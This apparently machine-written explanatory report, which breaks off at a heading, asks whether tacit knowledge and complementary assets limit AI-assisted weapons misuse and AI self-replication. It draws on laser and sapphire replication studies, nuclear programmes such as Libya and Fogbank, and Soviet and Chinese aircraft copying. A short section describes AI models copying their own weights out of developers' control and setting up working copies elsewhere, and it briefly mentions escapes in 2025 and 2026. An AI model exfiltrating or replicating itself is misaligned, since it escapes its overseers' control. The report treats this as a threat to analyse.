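# Do tacit knowledge and complementary assets limit AI self-replication and AI-assisted misuse?

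## Why a written design is often not enough: the laser studies and the basic ideas

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person or group uses but has not written down or cannot write down. Complementary assets are the other things needed to make a design useful, such as equipment, materials, suppliers, money and an organisation. Philosophers and sociologists developed the idea of tacit knowledge, and economists developed the idea of complementary assets. Together, these ideas help explain why someone who has the drawings for a device, or the published paper describing it, often fails to produce a working copy.

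Both ideas now bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. AI models supply technical information cheaply and in quantity, and one worry is that they will help people build weapons they could not have built before. Another is that a model might copy itself onto other computers and keep running outside human control. One reply to both worries is that information is only part of what the job takes. The strength of that reply depends on what else is needed and how hard it is to get. Some of the most careful evidence on this comes from studies of a small laser from the early 1970s.

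### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Its staff had run the first one two years earlier, under military secrecy. The device was neither large nor expensive. It needed perhaps £500 to £2,000 of equipment, much of it standard in any laser laboratory. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from.

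Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using journal articles, preprints and internal reports. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, by visiting it, telephoning it or exchanging staff with it. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period. Two people described failing to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but they could not get it to run or explain why, and gave up.

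Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work. Competing universities let visitors look round and answered their questions, but did not volunteer anything more. Even full openness would not have solved the problem, because the builders did not understand their own machines very well. One of them had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

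In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a mistake made by people who worked from the circuit diagram. Because the capacitor was big and heavy, they stood it on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current), and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built one too. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams show what connects to what, not how long the wires should be.

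People could also be too careful. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. Yet another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

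The evidence is narrow, covering only seven laboratories and one device, and Collins thought the field was probably "untypically suitable" for his argument because it was so new that nobody had learned its craft as a student. He also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. This was a real possibility, since one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Laboratories that failed to build a laser could sometimes buy one instead, as one British laboratory did.

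### A measurement that took twenty years to repeat

A quarter of a century later, Collins studied a case with a much longer delay. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how long it keeps ringing after being set vibrating. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, and a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this. Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow got beyond about 50 million until the summer of 1999, some twenty years after the Russian work.

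Visits between Glasgow and Moscow ended the deadlock. Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Chekhov returned a year later with a different crystal, and after working ninety hours at the apparatus in one week, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team soon repeated the result at Stanford, using an American-grown crystal and with no Russian scientist present.

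Chekhov's contribution was partly a set of choices: a very short thread to hang the crystal from, fine silk where Glasgow had used piano wire, a trace of animal fat on the thread, and a poorer vacuum for exploratory runs, which halved the pumping time. Some of this was already in the Moscow group's own book, which mentioned the fatty film and contained a drawing of a short suspension, though a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Nobody could put into words how much fat was right, and the experimenters judged it by the band it left on the crystal. The Glasgow leader thought the main lesson had been patience. His group would run the experiment for a morning, get the same figure several times and believe it, whereas Chekhov would go on for days, making tiny changes to the set-up.

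Collins claims only that tacit knowledge explains "at least some" of the twenty-year delay, so the delay doesn't measure how long this skill takes to pass from one group to another. The Cold War had kept the groups apart, and Western physicists suspected that the Russian crystals were special or that the Russian results were wrong. Once the visits began, success took about a year and three weeks of shared laboratory work. An Australian group also reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

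Trust also helped the Glasgow physicists. After a few days in Moscow they were sure that the Russian figures were genuine, and this belief kept them going through months of failure. A physicist who had built a different laser told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it." Such reassurance can shorten a project considerably, and unlike the feel for grease, it can sometimes be conveyed in a sentence.

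### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the fact that we know some things we cannot put into words. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, or even while believing a false explanation. People can teach skills, but Polanyi argued that a teacher's instructions leave a gap that the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and that in closing it the pupil discovers what the teacher could not say. Medical students, for example, read lists of symptoms but still have to learn at the bedside what a disease looks like.

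Polanyi wrote about what goes on in a person, while Collins cared more about how knowledge moves between groups. Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

- **Relational tacit knowledge** could be written down but has not been, because it is secret, overlooked or thought obvious. Some authors call it weak. The length of the capacitor lead is an example.
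- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is skill of hand and eye, which people learn by practice, as they learn to balance on a bicycle.
- **Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a team or community and not to any one member; some authors call it communal. Collins gives the case of a master baker. Machines can take over a great deal of the baker's work, but they cannot take over the judgement of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

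Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to a learner who lacks them, but they differ in what it would take to make them explicit. Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but that nobody can currently foresee doing so for the collective kind. He adds that much of what the TEA laser builders knew was relational.

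That remark somewhat weakens the 1974 study. If much of what the failed builders lacked was a sentence about a wire, the barrier would last only until someone wrote that sentence down. Largely for this reason, Collins finds relational knowledge the less interesting kind in theory. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) makes it the main subject, because secrets and omissions show how blurred the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. Lynch's emphasis seems right for judging what AI can add. A model trained on a vast amount of text may well give a novice the information that experts leave out, if someone once wrote it down or it follows from known physics, but the novice would still have to practise.

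### Complementary assets

A laser builder with all the necessary knowledge still needs mirrors, a workshop and funding. The economist David Teece called such things complementary assets in a 1986 paper on why inventors so often lose their market to imitators. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, describes the case of EMI, the British firm that developed the computerised X-ray scanner. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and was out of the business by the eighth year. Teece argues that know-how is almost never profitable unless it is combined with manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support, and that when a design is easy to imitate, success depends on who can get access to those assets.

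Teece sorts complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the innovation. Generic assets need no tailoring to it. For example, a factory can make running shoes with general-purpose equipment, except for the moulds for the soles. An asset is specialised if either it or the innovation depends on the other, and cospecialised if each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops it needed were cospecialised. In container shipping, the ships and port terminals depended on each other, but the lorries could go back to ordinary loads at little cost.

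Teece was asking who profits from an innovation, but his distinctions also help explain who can copy it. A copier can buy or rent generic assets on the open market. Cospecialised assets are harder to get, because somebody has to create them alongside the innovation and spend money on equipment that is worthless if the project fails. Buying can also leave the copier dependent on the supplier. Firms that license a petrochemical process often rely on the licensor for the catalyst, since chemical analysis of a catalyst does not reveal how to make one, and a licensor who stops supplying it can force the plant to close.

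Assets and skill can partly substitute for each other. The laboratory that bought its laser used money in place of know-how, and the one with the banister rail did the reverse. Collins lists "turnkey" equipment, which a manufacturer designs so that the user need not master a difficult procedure, among the ordinary ways a rare skill becomes routine. Lack of skill can therefore be a barrier in one decade but not in the next, once people can buy equipment that replaces it.

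### The bottleneck thesis

The argument about AI uses three more terms. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control. Self-replication goes further than copying weights. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy can then do the same.

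The *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* reproduces a rule of thumb from Leike, an AI safety researcher, that a developer controls a model if the model runs on the developer's servers. Leike thinks an escape would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make. But a backup does nothing until someone or something runs it on suitable hardware, so the question of complementary assets applies to runaway models as well as to weapons.

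A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process, so improving the other steps adds little. The bottleneck thesis is that tacit knowledge and complementary assets are the bottleneck for AI-assisted weapon-building, AI self-replication, or both. In the strong form of the thesis, a shortage of them prevents the outcome, while in the weak form it causes delay and raises the cost.

It is not always clear which form a published statement takes. A Nature editorial on biological weapons, for example, quotes the view that tacit knowledge "may be an important limiting factor" for unskilled people, which fits either form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of such weapons, given the practical barriers to making them, according to Inside Privacy (*International AI Safety Report 2026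 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

The difference matters for policy because a model that provides better information changes little if the strong form is true. If only the weak form is true, the model's effect depends on how much of the delay it removes. Both forms can also be true at once for different people. A three-year delay would inconvenience a government but stop a small group that only has enough money for six months.

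### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a project has five steps and every one has to work. Four have a 0.9 chance of success and the last has 0.1. If the steps are independent, so that success or failure at one says nothing about the others, the chances multiply:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

The project succeeds 6.6% of the time. Perfecting the four good steps raises that to just 10%, while raising only the weak step's chance of success to 0.5 brings it to 33%. So if the weak step is manual, an assistant that gives middling help at the bench adds about 26 percentage points, compared with about three for one that makes someone flawless at all the reading and planning.

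Economists have a version of this. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, takes the name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and writes a firm's expected output as

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, each q is the average share of the product's full value that survives one task, k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Because the q's multiply, improving one task adds more value when the other tasks are done well. In the five-step example, raising the weak step from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 26 percentage points for a team that scores 0.9 on every other step, but only 2.5 for a team that scores 0.5 on them. So if AI improves only one step, it most helps people who are already competent at the rest.

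Kremer assumes that within a single chain quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. This is true of only some work. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a class of "foolproof" jobs in which two mediocre workers equal one excellent one. A step that someone can easily retry is foolproof in a similar way. Ten independent tries at the weak step alone give a 65% chance of at least one success, which raises the whole project's chance of success to 43%. Twenty-nine tries raise the step's chance to 95%. Those tries would take about a month at a day each, but more than seven years at three months each. Much of the difference between the weak thesis and the strong one may depend on how much time and other resources a failed attempt takes.

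Retrying one step also requires knowing which step failed. The TEA laser builders often did not know, since a laser that does not fire looks much the same whatever is wrong with it. Someone who discovers a failure only at the end has to repeat the entire chain. Ten complete runs give a 49% chance of at least one success, slightly better than 43% because the good steps get further chances too, but they require doing every step ten times.

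All these figures assume that tries are independent. Kremer states this assumption openly, but it often fails. A 0.1 chance of success might mean that every try has a one in ten chance, whatever happened before. It could just as well mean that one builder in ten has the right idea and always succeeds while the other nine always fail, in which case trying again doesn't help. Rebuilding the laser from the same circuit diagram would not have helped either, since each new version would have had the same long lead. The Glasgow physicists had the same problem between Chekhov's two visits. They spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on a crystal he had left them, and never got past about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was a poor one, so more tries would not have helped.

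Dependence between attempts, or between steps, can also help the builder. People learn from failures, so a tenth attempt may be much better than the first. A good team tends to be good at most steps, so multiplying average success rates understates what the best teams can do. An adviser who can spot a fault common to all the attempts, whether a visiting physicist or an AI model, may help more than any number of repeated attempts.

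The cases range from nuclear weapons, military aircraft and biological weapons programmes to the laboratory trials, self-copying experiments and escapes of 2025 and 2026. The same four questions apply to each. What was missing? Could the people or the model buy it, hire it, steal it or learn it through practice? How long did that take? Did the lack stop the effort or only slow it?

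## Nuclear weapons: designs that could be worked out and factories that could not be copied

In 1945 the US government published an official account of how its scientists had made the atomic bomb, and much of the remaining physics has since become public. Many people have concluded that nuclear weapons are here for good, because governments that dismantled them all would still know how to build more. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed this conclusion in a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996).

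MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that skill lasts only as long as people practise it and train successors, unlike printed knowledge, which can survive almost anything. In their view, if all design and production stopped for about two generations, a later government could not copy the weapons from the surviving drawings and parts and would in effect have to reinvent them. They called this "uninvention". They did not claim that reinvention would be impossible, and they took no position on whether such a halt was likely or desirable.

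### What the designers could not write down

The physicists who planned Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, expected a small job. They thought the hard part would be producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in which the chain reaction takes place. In May 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan, from that autumn, allowed for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had also taken on purifying plutonium, but many were working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

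MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. By then American designers had programs of up to a million lines and the world's fastest computers, but they said the programs left out major pieces of physics. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25% of it. Knowing when to trust a program took judgement, which newcomers learned by working beside older designers. One interviewee thought a new designer needed five years to become useful, and another put full training at ten. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, "it's too dynamic."

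The factories depended on judgement too. Written specifications always left gaps, which production workers learned to fill. When a part was nicked or scratched, somebody had to decide whether it mattered, and designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement, since a ban looks more dangerous if judgement comes from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who had some reason to talk up their programs, denied the role of judgement. That seems a fair answer. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error.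 A state building its first bomb can settle for a larger, simpler design, for which judgement may matter much less.

### Copies that took longer than the original

The record of later programmes avoids this problem because it concerns first bombs. The table gives the dates MacKenzie and Spinardi collected, several of which are approximate.

| Country | Programme began | First test, or first weapon where there was no test | Years | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
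|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description, from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | A few papers left by Soviet advisers |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | about 11 | Unclear |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear |
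| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear |
| Pakistan | about 1974 | Uncertain | – | Reportedly a Chinese design |

No later programme built a bomb faster than the American one, although they all knew that it was possible. The Soviet team set out to copy an American weapon from a description that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and he later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

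The British had Fuchs himself and some twenty others who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them were working on the weapon. The British had also meant to copy the Los Alamos design, but they changed it twice.

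The nuclear cases don't quite fit the pattern of Collins's laser study, in which nobody succeeded without contact with a working laboratory. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb with papers but no experienced people, while Britain took five with both. The comparison is rough, because Britain was poorer and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. But it suggests that a state with enough engineers can re-create the missing skill, though doing so takes time and resources.

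Livermore's early history seems to support the opposite view. The laboratory opened in 1952 with full access to the documents at Los Alamos, yet its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. One left the tower that held the device standing. But the tests failed partly because Livermore had deliberately tried something new. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against any strong version of their view.

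The dates also cover two jobs, because every national programme had to produce its own fissile material as well as design a weapon. Production was a much bigger task than design. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to say how long design alone takes.

### Three physicists and a library

An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s separated weapon design from production. Officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know how far such a state could get without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records. In the spring of 1964, two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began trying to design a weapon from open literature alone. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and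 Pipkorn left the following year.

They could use the laboratory's computers and ask its staff for technical support, as long as that support also drew only on open information. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, because a member's facial expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track. This precaution was sensible, since the laser builders had picked up similar casual hints on visits.

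The work took about three person-years, and the final draft was ready in December 1966. James Frank, the experienced Livermore designer who edited the report, eventually told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. The work could probably have been done faster. The team chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and believed they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results.

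The same reviewers had technical doubts. According to the Nuclear Museum, they ran calculations on programs that the young physicists could not use and got different results. Censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders cannot tell how serious the disagreement was. Frank placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

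The organisers had excluded engineering and fabrication problems from the start. The team assumed that its imaginary country had a laboratory, an explosives plant and workshops. The report estimated that plutonium production facilities would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The final design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, but nobody built the device.

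The experiment therefore contradicts less of the uninvention argument than it appears to. It is good evidence that capable people can produce a simple design without an apprenticeship under earlier designers. The participants knew by 1964 that a bomb would work, and they had twenty years of published research in neighbouring fields to read. The experiment provides no evidence about manufacture, which required much of the skill in the Soviet and British programmes. Frank himself thought that blueprints would convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. Better access to information helps most with design, which was already a small part of the work for a state in 1967, at three person-years against a payroll of hundreds.

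### What Libya bought

Libya tried to buy its way past the expensive part. Its main supplier was A. Q. Khan, who had brought knowledge of uranium enrichment from the European firm Urenco to Pakistan and later sold it through a clandestine network. Enrichment turns natural uranium into material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and one way to do it uses large numbers of linked centrifuges, known as cascades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, reconstructed the dealings after Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives this sequence:

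- **Early 1980s to 1992:** A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians to develop centrifuges. They never got one to work.
- **1984:** Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology. Libya declined, because an official judged the scientific and industrial demands too great.
- **1989 to 1991:** Libya bought information from Khan after all, and felt that it had overpaid.
- **1997:** The network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and components for another 200.
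- **October 2000:** Libya completed its first successful test of a single machine.
- **Late 2000 to April 2002:** Technicians began installing three small cascades, the largest of 64 machines. They had finished none of them when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.
- **2000 to 2003:** Libya ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type and then doubled the order. Components began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but they did not add up to complete machines.

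Libya also received documents on weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002. It told the inspectors that it had never worked on them, and they found no sign that it had. The inspectors concluded that Libya lacked the capability to design or manufacture weapon components. According to NTI, a non-profit organisation, Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif put the total cost at roughly $40 million, while Western officials said Libya paid up to $100 million to Pakistani scientists alone.

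Libya had money, a willing seller and suppliers in thirteen countries, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer thinks it lacked a state that could run a complicated project. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, which draws on interviews with Libyan officials, describes the programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another. In War on the Rocks, Braut-Hegghammer argues that rulers like Gaddafi weaken institutions to keep power for themselves, and then have nobody to plan the work or tell them that it is failing. Saif Gaddafi and the programme's last head both thought that Libya was five years from a weapon when the programme stopped, which was clearly unrealistic.

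Libya is still not a clean test, because it gave up for political reasons while a large order was only partly filled. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, doubts that full delivery would have been enough, because Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to use a purchased weapons complex. Teece's petrochemical firms similarly depend on a licensor for their catalyst. Dennis's argument seems right for the first years of operation, though Libyan staff might have learned the skills in time.

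### Relearning Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, needed a new supply to extend the W76's life. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains what went wrong.

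Factories had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA recognised the danger in 2000 and made a reasonable plan. The agency would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material.

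NNSA carried out none of this properly. The new plant started about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Money for the pilot plant went to other programmes for a time. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and a crash effort to fix them failed. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay. The Navy may have waited longer still. In June 2009, *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public*, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, relayed a newspaper report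 that the Navy had not yet received any refurbished warheads.

Fogbank is the closest thing to a real case of uninvention, and the loss was reversible. The $69 million was about 2% of the W76 programme's estimated cost at the time. Lost skill was also only part of the problem, since GAO points out that the plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. But the United States had to relearn how to make only one material, and it had a pilot plant, working warheads and three weapons laboratories. Relearning everything at once without them would be a much larger task.

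Nobody has run that experiment. The closest case is the end of full nuclear testing, which MacKenzie and Spinardi feared would erode designers' judgement. Their fear had a precedent in the voluntary testing halt that began in 1958, when staff came to trust their calculations more. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affects weapons. Since the 1990s the American laboratories have trained a new generation with supercomputers and smaller experiments, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, though their senior managers still say that the stockpile's reliability rests on expert judgement. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions.

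### Delay and prevention

Still, states that tried hard for long enough mostly got the bomb. The table above lists nine countries, and North Korea has since joined them. Dennis accepts this point and calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because a programme without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. The evidence from states supports the weak form of the bottleneck thesis much better than the strong one.

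The reply is flawed because a table of successes leaves out the programmes that stopped, and people tend to judge whether a state "tried hard" partly by whether it succeeded. Iraq certainly tried, spending some fifteen years on the effort and buying much of the equipment it wanted, yet it had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the slowness to a shortage of skilled people and to an Israeli air raid in 1981 that disabled a key reactor. How close Iraq came is still disputed. *Unclear Physics*, a Wilson Center event page for Braut-Hegghammer's book, states that "Iraq almost managed it".

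Iraq and Libya also show how delay can stop a programme altogether. Each programme was slow enough for something else to end it, a war in Iraq and a diplomatic deal in Libya, though neither had met an impossible step. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has a one in ten chance each year of being ended by war, sabotage, a new government or a deal. A four-year effort then has a 66% chance of reaching its end, a ten-year effort 35% and a twenty-year effort 12%. Anything that cut ten years to five, such as a foreign adviser or an AI model, would raise the chance from 35% to 59%, even if it only sped up steps the programme could already complete.

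States' success is weak evidence about small groups, which can tolerate far less delay but might accept a much cruder weapon than any state has wanted. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that their findings do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. Decades after the Livermore experiment, Selden thought a terrorist group could do it if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Any such group would first need fissile material, and the National Security Archive still considers obtaining it the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

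## Military aircraft: copying with and without an industry behind it

While Soviet physicists worked on a copy of the American atomic bomb, Soviet aircraft designers were copying the Boeing B-29, the bomber that could carry it. The B-29 programme had cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the wartime bomb project. In July 1944 a B-29 damaged over Manchuria made an emergency landing at Vladivostok. Three others soon came down in Soviet territory, one of them in a crash. The Soviet Union eventually let the crews go but kept the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes what Soviet engineers did with them.

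### The Tu-4

In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 and gave him two years. Tupolev was already developing a heavy bomber, but it was late and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. His engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference and flew the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings, according to CBS News, and 900 factories and research institutes worked on the project. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order. More than 270 were in service by 1950, and in 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb.

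Stalin wanted an exact copy, because a change to one part would force changes to others. Tupolev, who had been a prisoner until 1941, also knew that the secret police might treat even a harmless change as treason. But Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American dimensions, so the engineers had to work out how strong each part needed to be and choose a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet. They still kept the aircraft within 1% of its planned weight. They also had to reproduce unfamiliar plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants and, according to Warfare History Network, new alloys. The hardest job was copying the system of analogue computers that aimed the guns remotely, which used parts that Soviet industry had never made.

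The Soviet engineers did not have to copy the B-29's engine, because Soviet factories had built engines under licence from the American firm Wright for years and had a suitable one of their own. It had some of the same early faults as the B-29's. The Soviet Union had also led the world in large bombers in the 1930s. The two years usually cited for the copying therefore exclude long experience with both the most difficult component and large bombers.

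The Tu-4 flew for years as a bomber, tanker and test aircraft, though it never fought in a decisive battle. The project also trained thousands of workers and modernised suppliers across the industry. By forcing so many organisations to work on the copy, the state created some of the complementary assets.

### The argument that copying has become harder

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that a rising power can no longer catch up by copying. They say copying beats inventing only if the inventor's know-how spreads easily and the copier has, or can quickly build, the laboratories, factories and skilled staff to use what it learns, which they call absorptive capacity. They think the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

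They count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The B-29's 105,000 parts don't fit this series well, perhaps because it was so large or people count components differently. Their software figures show a clearer change. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 stealth fighter has 1.7 million and the newer F-35 has 5.6 million. Tolerances have also tightened, and three screws that protrude less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

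Stolen information is less useful when the thief lacks the tools to apply it. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union details of how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers. Know-how is also spread across more people than before. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector today could therefore supply only a fraction of what is needed to copy the aircraft.

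Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers, Germany and China. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although the head of the German navy had obstructed research on turbines and neglected the intelligence he received. German firms could apply what they already knew about steel and chemicals. China had much better access to foreign technology. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. It also made Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, and Russian experts trained its workers.

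China still struggled. At one point the Chinese engines in its version of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Russian aircraft. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and an advanced engine it was developing exploded in a 2015 ground test. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began. The F-22 had also taken about twenty years, so copying had saved China little or no time.

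The evidence on cost is weaker. Gilli and Gilli quote estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and conclude that China saved only 14 to 20%, but those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30%. Prices per aircraft are also a poor guide to development costs, where a copier would expect to save most. Gilli and Gilli also rely on anonymous sources for some claims about engine trouble. This is hard to avoid with a secret programme, but it means outsiders cannot check those claims.

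### Objections and replies

The most common objection came from political scientists, who said that a state with enough political will finds a way to copy. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli replied that some production techniques take a very long time to master, however much a government wants them. He said that imitation had become much more difficult but not impossible, which this report calls the weak form of the bottleneck thesis.

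Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military affairs, wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that the article could overturn scholars' assumptions about how military technology spreads. But he objected that China was behind only the United States in stealth. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little in a contest between stealth aircraft and radar, because a tiny defect can make an aircraft detectable. They also pointed out that stealth had spread slowly, even though a Soviet physicist had published an explanation in 1962 of how to reduce radar reflections.

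That is a good reply about air combat between great powers, but it narrows the thesis to weapons that have to beat the world's best defences. The thesis then doesn't cover the cruder weapons that a small group might settle for.

The Gillis had quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded, and International Security, which had published the original article, printed the exchange as *Correspondence* (2019).

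### Chinese engines since then

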